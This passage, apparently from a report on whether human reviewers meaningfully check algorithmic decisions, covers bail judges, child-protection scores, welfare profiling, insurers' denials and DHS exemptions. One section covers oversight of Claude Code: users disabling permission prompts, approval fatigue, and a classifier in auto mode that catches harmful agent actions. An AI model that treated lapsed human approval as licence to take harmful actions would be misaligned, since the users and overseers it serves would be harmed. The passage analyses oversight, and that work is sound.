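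Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the way the court assigns cases. Which judge a defendant gets depends largely on who is on shift, so the judges see similar defendants, but some release more of them than others. With invented numbers, the method works like this:

1. A judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those released commit misconduct.
2. To release the same share, the algorithm would free the 80% of defendants with the lowest risk scores. The judges jailed some of these people, so their outcomes are missing.
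3. Within this low-score group, judges who release 80% see misconduct among 14% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it among 15%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 16%.
4. The judge's 18% is two points above the algorithm's 16%, so the judge's choices made misconduct more common.

Because the comparison holds the release rate fixed, it doesn't penalise a judge for being more lenient than the algorithm. It assumes that the line can be extended in this way, and that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. The second assumption is more plausible here than in most jobs, because the law in this city requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

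Researchers can also compare cases in which people saw the algorithm's output with cases in which they didn't. Sometimes researchers assign cases to the two groups at random, and sometimes an accident creates a similar split. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a US county whose software could display a risk score in morning meetings on child protection but not in afternoon ones. Such comparisons show what difference the score makes overall, but not which overrides were right. It also helps to have outcome data that exist whatever the reviewer decides, such as a child's hospital records.

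### Systems that people rarely overrule

In 2014, Polish job centres began to use a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, 2% of people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. The result was formally only advice to staff, but the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile. In such a system, a low rate of changes is poor evidence that staff agreed with the profiles.

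AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the people being profiled had no right to learn how the system worked, challenge its result or demand that a person intervene. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the questions and scoring rules through freedom of information requests, one of which went to court. Poland withdrew the system in 2019, after the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it.

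Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2010 to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend. Justice professionals make the final decision on parole and can disagree with the tool. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, the professionals' evaluations match the tool's result in the great majority of cases. RisCanvi was still in use in 2025, when the Catalan government planned to update it.

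Counts of how often professionals disagree with RisCanvi exclude inmates who have no current result. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time, either because staff had never assessed them or because their last assessment was more than six months old.

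Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a victim of gender-based violence will be assaulted again. The police have used it nationwide since 2007, in at least six million cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish inmates not to be automatically monitored in fear of AI Act*. A *New York Times* investigation, cited by Spain in English (2025), found that officers relied heavily on VioGén and rarely challenged it. Some of the women it rated at low or no risk suffered further abuse, and dozens were killed. In January 2025 the government replaced it with VioGén 2, which drops the "no risk" category and requires officers to enter more detail about victims.

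These deaths show that officers left some fatal errors uncorrected, but not that more overrides would have saved lives on balance. Across millions of cases, even an accurate tool would rate some future victims as low risk, and an officer who raised ratings at random would mostly move protection to the wrong women. Some of the agreement between officers and VioGén may also come from the officers' influence on the tool, because they supply information it uses. An officer who thinks the risk is low may answer the questions accordingly and then see the expected rating.

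### Bail judges who overrule often and usually badly

American judges disagree with risk scores much more often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes several studies that found frequent overrides. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges, who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judges received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and facts that the algorithm doesn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges.

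The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The algorithm recommended detention in only about 16% of cases, so despite the higher override rate for detention, the judges were harsher than it advised with about ten of every 100 defendants and more lenient with about nine.

On average, these overrides made decisions worse. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges chose no better than they would have by overriding at random.

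The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar records, so a court could not have told them apart by counting overrides, which is the problem the theory predicts. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also jailed more low-risk people after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, with no detectable fall in misconduct. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

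Allowing only the best tenth of judges to override would be difficult because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify most of that tenth reliably, even with hundreds of cases each. The better judges had about as much experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Teaching all judges which facts matter may be more practical, but Angelova and colleagues did not test that.

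A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed about 1,900 decisions on whether to require cash bail or release the defendant on a signature. They randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw a recommendation from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
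|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation three-quarters of the time when the judge saw it, but showing it raised agreement by only about six cases in 100. An ordinary court file would contain only the second column, so a reader might conclude that the judge followed the tool in all the matching cases. An approval rate alone, whether high or low, therefore doesn't show how much a tool influences decisions.

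Seeing the tool's recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Letting the tool decide alone would probably have made them worse, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well anyway.

The results of Ben-Michael and colleagues only partly conflict with those of Angelova and colleagues. Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges choose the right people to release when the number released stays the same. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. A tool can be good at ranking defendants by risk and still recommend bail for too many of them. The courts and tools also differed, and the Wisconsin trial involved far fewer judges, so it can't measure how much judges vary.

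Overrides can also make decisions more or less fair. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes research from Kentucky, where judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool was part of a reform meant to increase releases, but releases did not rise and racial disparities grew. In Virginia, following a sentencing tool would have led to longer sentences for young people, and judges prevented some of that harm by departing from it.

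### Managers and hiring tests

Research on hiring has produced a similar finding to the study of 62 bail judges. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that hiring managers who often overruled the results of job tests made worse hires overall. Employers can observe the performance only of people they hired, so the study compares managers with one another rather than comparing each override with the hire the test would have chosen. Managers who overrule a lot may also differ in other ways, such as having weaker applicants or jobs that are harder to fill. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that frequent overruling reflects good judgement.

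### Child welfare workers and a faulty score

The most favourable evidence for human review comes from child protection. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a tool that predicts from public records whether a reported child will later be placed in foster care. Workers see a score from 1 to 20 and decide whether to send someone to investigate (to "screen in" the report). In the first years, the tool labelled the highest-scoring cases "mandatory screen-in", but workers could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

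For part of the period up to the end of 2017, a technical fault caused the software to read some records wrongly, often as zeros, and so display some wrong scores. This created something close to a seeded-error test. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

Workers overrode 34% of all "mandatory" labels and 43% of those that appeared only because of the fault. This detection rate for false labels was about three times the rate at which paid testers stopped dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. But workers also overrode up to a third of the correct labels, so they were only moderately good at telling false labels from correct ones. A miscalculated label also wasn't always bad advice, since something in the phone call might have justified a visit anyway.

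Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases in which the true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The results suggest that this was good judgement, since more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families investigated in that range. Nobody knows how many of the families they did not investigate also needed help.

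De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why these workers did well. They could still read the original records, where the data were correct, they had heard the details of the allegation, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool displayed a score without its inputs. If workers had seen the false zeros in those inputs, they might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the summary and not opened the records.

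*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) studied the same type of work and found that less experienced workers kept closer to the scores. However, it found no evidence that experienced workers were better at compensating for wrong scores. Access to independent information may therefore have mattered more than experience for catching errors.

Allegheny has since given the tool more influence over the decision. The software now preselects an investigation for most families with scores of 18 to 20, and no investigation for scores of 12 or less when every child is at least seven (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Supervisors can change either default and regularly do. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced.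 Afterwards, workers made fewer unnecessary investigations and missed fewer children who were later removed from home, among both Black and white children. The racial gap in investigations, which had been about 11 percentage points, narrowed by 3.3 points. The comparison was not randomised, and Vaithianathan has led the development of such tools.

### When disagreement improves outcomes

Two randomised trials have tested risk scores with working staff. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied 4,681 reports in a Colorado county where teams of about five decide which families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could look up a risk score but did not have to follow it. Teams consulted the score in at least 73% of these decisions.

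Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose teams had access to the score, compared with the other group. Hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone has investigated the family, so this result avoids much of the problem of unseen outcomes. The teams carried out no more investigations than before, either overall or among children with high scores. They used the score to make better choices about which children to investigate, though they often didn't follow it.

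Grimon and Mills could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone, so they estimated how well it might have done. They conclude that teams with the score probably outperformed the algorithm by itself. Notes from the meetings suggest this was partly because the score summarised the family's history, which left the teams more time to discuss things it didn't include, such as a recent change at home. The teams also seemed to consider which children an investigation would help, while the algorithm predicted only which were at risk.

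*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Here too the supervisors could overrule the score, but the result doesn't separate the value of their overrides from that of the score.

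In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a risk score. Discussions averaged 12.15 minutes, including about three on the family's history and four and a half on the new report, and ranged from one minute to 40.

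Teams with access to the score looked at it only after they had discussed the case and formed a first view. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which the score changed the decision, both from no action to some form of follow-up. Across the sample, scores and decisions were not significantly related. Caseworkers never questioned a score that matched their view. When it differed, they explained it away, usually by saying that it gave too much weight to old events or left out context. They dismissed scores in the middle of the range as uninformative.

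Some of their objections were sound. The tool did not use the current allegation, so it could not take into account that a parent had just injured a child. Other objections were guesses, because the staff had little training in how the tool worked, and some wrongly thought it used the parents' criminal records. The study has no data on what happened to the children, so it can't show whether the caseworkers were right to stick to their own judgment. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them.

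The difference in timing may help explain why the score was useful in one Colorado county and almost irrelevant in the other. People can use a score to notice neglected facts in a discussion only if they see it before they make up their minds. Requiring reviewers to judge first protects them from being led by the algorithm, but in Douglas County it may also have prevented them from learning anything from it.

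These trials are an exception. Green (2022) concluded in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. The Colorado teams had advantages that many reviewers lack, including colleagues in the room, information the algorithm did not have, and authority over the decision from the start.

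### Commands and plans in Claude Code

Software companies can count far more approvals than courts or counties can. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex but think about plans.

That is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned users to review plans or commands, and the two differ in ways other than the attention they get. A plan comes before the work starts and is partly a matter of taste, and rejecting it is an easy way to ask for a better one. Most commands are harmless steps in work the user has already requested, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Rejections are also less rare than a 3% rate may sound, since a user who sees 50 prompts will reject one or two on average.

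The 97% also leaves out commands that no person was asked to approve. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and in most cases the rule was broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such behaviour to approval fatigue, in which people stop attending closely to what they approve.

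Anthropic also compared harm in manual mode with harm in auto mode, where the classifier does the checking. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. An AI model graded each session on how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in manual mode and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

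Users chose their own mode, so the difference may reflect the work they were doing. Someone changing a live database has good reason to approve each step personally, as Anthropic recommends, and such sessions have more potential for serious harm. Auto mode might also attract more experienced users, or users with safer projects.

Comparing only flagged sessions can also make one mode look safer when the two are equally safe. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 24. If they flag 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto sessions in total, the harmful shares of flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each type its systems flagged. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence that the classifier catches more dangerous commands than people do, because both were given the same commands.

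### Why some reviewers disagree more

Polish job centres and American courts differ in so many ways that comparing their records can't isolate why people overrule algorithms more often in one than in the other. Comparisons within one system, or between similar ones, are more informative.

Heavy caseloads probably encourage approval but don't guarantee it. Bail hearings mostly lasted less than five minutes, and the 62 judges usually made up their minds beforehand from the written report, but they still overrode 18% of recommendations. Claude Code can prompt a developer for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Volume may matter most when the proposals look alike and very few are wrong, as with Claude Code's prompts.

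Professional standing seems to make people more willing to disagree with an algorithm. Judges have independent legal authority and need nobody's permission, while Polish clerks worked under rules that discouraged changes. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* also found that senior child welfare workers departed from the scores more than junior ones did. But most of the judges made worse decisions by disagreeing, and the senior workers were apparently no better at correcting wrong scores.

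An algorithm's influence on a decision depends partly on how its output is presented. A score of 12 out of 20 doesn't specify whether to investigate a family, and the Douglas County caseworkers mostly ignored such scores. A preselected answer is harder to ignore. In Allegheny, the tool reduced racial gaps mainly among high-risk families, for whom the software is likely to preselect an investigation. This fits a model by McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in which people treat a recommendation as a default and are reluctant to depart from it, apart from any information it contains. Preselected answers can therefore make decisions more consistent, but they also make people more likely to follow the algorithm's mistakes.

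Extra work is one thing that discourages people from disagreeing with an algorithm. Allegheny's call workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a "mandatory" label, and some told interviewers that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the work of disagreeing. They still rejected a third of these labels, so a moderate obstacle doesn't stop people who have their own information and a boss who may agree with them.

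Fear of blame can affect decisions even when disagreeing takes no effort. In a study of bail decisions, the economist Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. She suggests that they reduced the judges' liability for mistakes, since a judge who follows a recommendation to release someone can put some of the blame on the algorithm if the release goes wrong. By the same logic, a judge who releases someone against a recommendation is more exposed to blame. Yet the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did this in 54% of the cases in which the algorithm recommended detention, so fear of blame can't have been their only consideration.

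## Surveys of how common nominal approval is

Records from courts, counties and software companies show how people review proposals in a few places, but not how many organisations work this way. The main evidence on how common the practice is comes from regulators' surveys and government agencies' published lists of AI uses. These sources show that AI very often advises a person who then makes the decision. They can't show how often that person's approval is nominal, because their questions are mostly about whether a person takes part and seldom about how much the person checks or changes.

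### Banks and insurers in the UK

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey on the subject that the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey, which had detailed questions about AI agents. Firms could report more than one kind of use:

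| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, where a person must approve certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. The table has no separate row for nominal approval, so a lender would report decision support whether its staff accept every recommendation within seconds or rework every file.

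Most of these agents don't yet handle decisions like Laura's insurance claim. Firms mainly use them for office productivity and coding. No more than 9% of firms use agents, or expect to within a year, for any one sensitive activity, such as making payments or approving outcomes for customers. But agents are only one kind of AI, and a bank can base a loan decision on an ordinary scoring model.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covered all kinds of AI at 118 firms. Of the uses they reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous. Only 2% of uses were fully autonomous. The 2% from 2026 is a share of firms rather than uses, so the matching figures do not show that nothing changed.

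Survey results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Banking Dive cites a report by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the UK survey. The surveys had different samples, but the likelier reason for the gap is that "autonomy" can include an agent that acts within fixed rules, which the UK survey counts separately from "broad autonomy".

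The UK survey also provides a little more evidence about the quality of oversight. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. Many firms therefore have written rules for supervising AI but do not regularly check how it performs.

### Health insurers in the US

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of US state insurance regulators, has published a more detailed survey. Sixteen states sent it to large health insurers in October 2024 and asked for replies by January 2025, so the results are almost two years old. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* reports that 93 companies took part and 84% of them used AI or machine learning.

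The summary overstates the share of companies that use AI to deny prior authorisations, the advance approvals that insurers require for some treatments. Its figure of 12% comes from a question about whether a company "currently use, plan to use, or is exploring" such a tool. Nine of the 76 companies that sell individual policies answered yes, and only four of those had one in production. For tools that approve prior authorisations, 52 companies answered yes and 29 had one in production.

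The number of companies whose AI affects refusals may still be higher than four. One insurer wrote that its model was meant to approve a request or pass it to a person for normal review, never to deny it. Others described tools that extract or summarise clinical records for the clinician who decides. An insurer can truthfully report that it doesn't use AI for denials even if its clinicians refuse treatment after reading only an AI's summary.

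The survey also required companies to divide their algorithms into four groups according to their part in decisions. Averaging the 84 companies' answers gives these results:

| Type of use, as the survey defined it | Average share of algorithms | Companies that answered 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Automation: no human intervention on execution | 3% | 54 |
| Augmentation: the model suggests an answer and a person decides | 31% | 27 |
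| Support: the model gives information but suggests no decision | 45% | 19 |
| Other | 21% | 66 |

Nominal approval falls under augmentation, which by definition means that the person makes the decision. A company therefore had no way to report that the person usually signs whatever the model suggests.

The percentages also count algorithms rather than decisions. Suppose an insurer has 20 algorithms. Each year, one pays a million claims without human involvement, and the other 19 each advise staff on 1,000 cases. The insurer would report 5% automation, although about 98% of the decisions were automatic. One company complained that the question was badly worded and asked, "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?"

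Many answers look like rough guesses. Twenty-one companies put automation at exactly 5%, and 22 put support at exactly 50%. Some of these may be sister companies that filed the same answers, since a few written comments are also identical. If so, the survey contains fewer than 84 independent answers.

A yes-or-no question about human involvement was even less informative. All nine companies that were using, planning or exploring AI to negotiate bills with out-of-network providers answered that human intervention was required.

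### Lists of AI in the US government

US federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies in the 2025 edition, 105% more than the 1,757 it gives for 2024. Other reports put the 2024 figure at 2,133, which would make the increase 69%.

These totals are a poor measure of how many decisions AI influences. An entry can be a chatbot for drafting emails or a system that helps choose whom to arrest. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, reports that most of the listed uses were still at the pilot stage or earlier. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* adds that agencies compile the lists themselves and that some offices are unsure what to include.

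The inventories do identify the uses with the most serious consequences. An April 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, defines a use of AI as high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. For these uses, an agency must assess the system's likely effects, train the staff who use it, let affected people appeal and let the public comment, unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement.

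Under the memo, agencies presume that some kinds of use are high-impact, but officials can decide that a particular tool doesn't meet the definition. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an independent reconstruction of the government's data, contains 445 high-impact uses and another 110 that agencies presumed were high-impact but then decided were not.

### How human review takes a tool off the high-impact list

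The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has made heavy use of this exception. FedScoop counted 51 active DHS uses that were high-impact and 46 that the department had presumed to be high-impact but determined were not. DHS therefore exempted nearly half of these 97 uses, compared with about a fifth for the government as a whole. Many of the exempted tools belong to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which together account for over half of the department's listed uses, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

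One exempted tool is Palantir's ELITE, which uses AI to extract addresses from records and gives ICE officers leads on people they may want to deport. The US Department of Homeland Security says it exempted the tool because the AI outputs only standardised address data and officers "review and validate" that data before they decide what to do. The department therefore does not consider the address a principal basis for any action that follows.

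The department's argument has some merit. An address is not itself a decision to arrest somebody, and an officer who compares it with a second, independent record could catch a mistake. But in its justification, the department doesn't state how officers validate an address, how long they spend on it or how many addresses they reject.

*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) argues that the exception rests on a fallacy, because an AI system has already chosen what to show and what to leave out before anyone reviews its output. Froude is an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward and wrote in a personal capacity. Her clearest example is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border and alerts agents. DHS does not classify the tower as high-impact because it "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. But agents can't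 watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. They can recognize a false alarm when they arrive, but if the tower detected a person, the encounter has already begun.

Whether an output is a principal basis for a decision should depend on how much it influences that decision. Part of Froude's argument goes too far, because she holds that people can't review an output without being influenced by it, and if any influence were enough, an ordinary search engine could qualify. Just Security, a legal and policy site, offers a more workable reading of similar wording in the previous administration's rules. Because the phrase is "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", the output need only be an important factor in the decision. By that standard, the tower's alerts easily qualify, and ELITE's addresses probably do too, since officers can't go to a home they haven't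 located.

DHS could test how ELITE affects officers' decisions by copying the Dane County bail trial. Officers would research a random sample of cases without ELITE, and DHS would compare which leads they act on with and without it.

The exemption makes such evidence less likely to appear, because a department that reports human review avoids the mandatory impact assessment and training, which could help to establish whether the review works. FedScoop reported on later cases in which DHS lowered a tool's classification. Bowman, a critic, told FedScoop that CBP had done the required work for one system and then deleted the evidence of it, and that a system's documentation shrinks once DHS lowers its estimate of the risk.

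State insurance regulators rejected a similar argument while designing a questionnaire for examining insurers' AI. A life insurers' association had asked them to leave out algorithms that don't make autonomous decisions. They refused because such systems still influence decisions, according to minutes published by the NAIC (2026).

### What managers and officials say about review

Health insurers in the American survey also answered a question about how much human intervention their AI involved. Their written answers mostly describe company policy. One wrote that staff keep "ultimate decision-making authority" over any clinical refusal. This answer establishes formal authority but omits how many cases each person handles and what happens to someone who often disagrees with the AI.

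In interviews, reviewers can describe pressures that policies leave out, as some of Allegheny County's call workers did. Their accounts can reveal obstacles that a manager hasn't noticed, but not how common those obstacles are elsewhere.

Some officials say openly that they lack the staff for review. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington on October 21, 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He instead wants agents with minimal privileges to do the work and report back, while the department continuously monitors its networks.

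Rojas was talking about IT and security work, and his solution is less suited to decisions on farm payments or food aid. Restricted privileges can stop an agent from deleting a database, because the department can forbid that action in advance. They are much less useful against a wrongful refusal of benefits, because the system has to be able to refuse them. Rojas's position still has an advantage over nominal approval, because a department that admits it has nobody to check each action has a reason to build other safeguards.

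Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at CBP, disagreed at the same event and supported keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, where whoever hands it over remains responsible for the consequences. Other officials stressed governance more than approval of individual actions. An official from the National Institutes of Health described building policy controls into the systems that run AI, and one from the National Nuclear Security Administration described using only selected models, with continuous monitoring.

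Financial regulators have raised similar doubts. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. This approach could make senior managers responsible who can change the system or hire more reviewers. It would achieve less if firms blamed the employee who clicks "approve", as Wagner describes in cases of quasi-automation.

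### Why self-reports are weak evidence

Organisations have an incentive to report that people supervise their AI. For DHS, human review helps to take a tool off the high-impact list. If state law requires human review of denials, an insurer that reported none would be admitting to breaking the law. The states behind the health survey tried to reduce this incentive by keeping each company's answers confidential and agreeing not to use them to judge compliance. But they still regulate the companies, so the companies probably answered with some caution.

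The person who fills in the survey may also not know how reviewers approve decisions in practice. A compliance officer can confirm that the procedure requires a signature without having watched anybody sign. Asking reviewers directly avoids that problem, but they may not want to admit to approving files unread, since that means admitting to not doing the job. They may also not notice their own deference. The analysts in the farming trial, for example, seldom mentioned the agent that had shaped their choices.

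Surveys could be more useful if they collected numbers instead of descriptions. If an insurer reports that clinicians review every refusal, a regulator could ask how many refusals they sign and how many hours they spend on reviews. Ten clinicians who each spend 30 hours a week on reviews and together sign 18,000 refusals a week have an average of one minute for each, which is too little to read most medical records. An average of ten minutes would make careful review possible, but wouldn't prove that it took place.

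Some companies may already have data on nominal approval. One health insurer told regulators that its monitoring can include tools that time people's decisions to detect automation bias. Timing could identify reviewers who approve too fast to have read the file, and a regulator could then ask what share of deliberately planted errors those reviewers catch.

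## Case reports from insurance and public benefits

Surveys can record that a clinician signs every refusal, but they rarely record what the clinician does before signing. Leaked documents, lawsuits and public inquiries sometimes do, and they can show how review failed in one organisation. One clear case is enough to disprove the idea that a signature guarantees somebody read the file.

Case reports can't show how often human review fails, because reporters and lawyers hear about failures more than successes. Suppose 10 of 100 offices review badly, and the public learns about half of the bad offices but only 2% of the good ones. The public will then know of five bad offices and about two good ones, so most known cases will be failures even though most offices review well. Reports also overrepresent wrongful refusals, since a patient who is refused treatment has a reason to complain and a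 clinic that receives an undeserved payment does not.

### Refusals at Cigna and UnitedHealth

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") compares the diagnosis code on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which the company considers the billed test or treatment necessary. Cigna pays if the code is on the list; otherwise, one of its doctors has to sign the refusal. Under insurance rules in many US states, the doctor is supposed to judge whether the care was medically necessary.

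In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former staff, that the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening patients' files. The figure of 1.2 seconds per refusal comes from this reporting and is an average over more than 300,000 claims in about two months of 2022. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

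At an average of 1.2 seconds per refusal, the doctors could have reviewed few claims carefully, even if they divided their time unevenly. The 300,000 refusals would have taken 100 hours in total. If the doctors had spent all of that time on two-minute reviews and none on the remaining claims, they could have reviewed only 3,000 claims, or 1%.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is a simple way to match codes and involves no AI, that it speeds up payment for routine, low-cost tests, and that it does not deny anyone care because the check comes after treatment. Checking after treatment reduces the harm of a wrong refusal, although somebody still has to pay the bill. The simplicity of the matching is a weaker defence of the review. If comparing two codes settles the matter, 1.2 seconds may be long enough, but then the doctor adds nothing. A doctor who opened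 the file could notice that a clerk had typed the wrong code, or that the patient's symptoms justified the test anyway. Few of these mistakes would surface later, since one internal document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish what Cigna's doctors had done.

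The allegations against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, are about pressure on staff more than speed. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate, from the records of earlier patients, how many days a patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Many of the patients being assessed had Medicare Advantage plans. Staff were supposed to follow each patient's progress, and doctors to decide under Medicare's rules when coverage should end.

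The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed this target risked discipline. For 100 patients with a predicted stay of 20 days each, a 1% margin is 20 days in total. A case manager who gave four of them five extra days each would use up the margin for all 100.

UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and that doctors make coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria. That could be true even if the reported target existed, because a doctor can make the final decision while the people who prepare the case are under pressure to match the algorithm's number.

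Patients' families filed a class action in November 2023, alleging that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%. Newspapers repeated this figure widely. It comes from the share of appealed refusals that patients won, and the families also alleged that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. The figures don't show how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to almost 100%.

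In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims and allowed two, for breach of contract, to continue. The policy documents had told patients that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so who actually made them matters to these claims. This ruling also made no findings of fact.

The evidence that refusals rose is firmer. In October 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee reported, from the company's own data, that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. This doesn't show that nH Predict caused the increase or that the extra refusals were wrong.

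### Medicare's WISeR trial

Much of what is known about Cigna and UnitedHealth comes from leaks. The WISeR trial is a public programme, so its rules are published and a lawsuit has forced the release of internal records.

According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a licensed clinician must review every refusal, but approvals can be automatic. Jeremy Friese runs Humata Health, the firm that reviews requests in Oklahoma. He told KFF Health News, in a story republished by Local News Matters, that its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of the cases where the clinical data support approval. A person must decide the other 12% of those cases, along with any requests that should be refused.

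Some requests fail for administrative rather than medical reasons. CMS lets firms dismiss a request that lacks a valid patient number or billing detail, and nobody reviews a dismissed request for medical necessity. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that doctors in Arizona got approval from the reviewing firm, Zyter, but Medicare then refused to pay because the bill lacked a tracking number that often arrived days later.

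#### What a refusal pays

The reviewing firms earn nothing for an approval. For a refusal that stands, CMS pays them

benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

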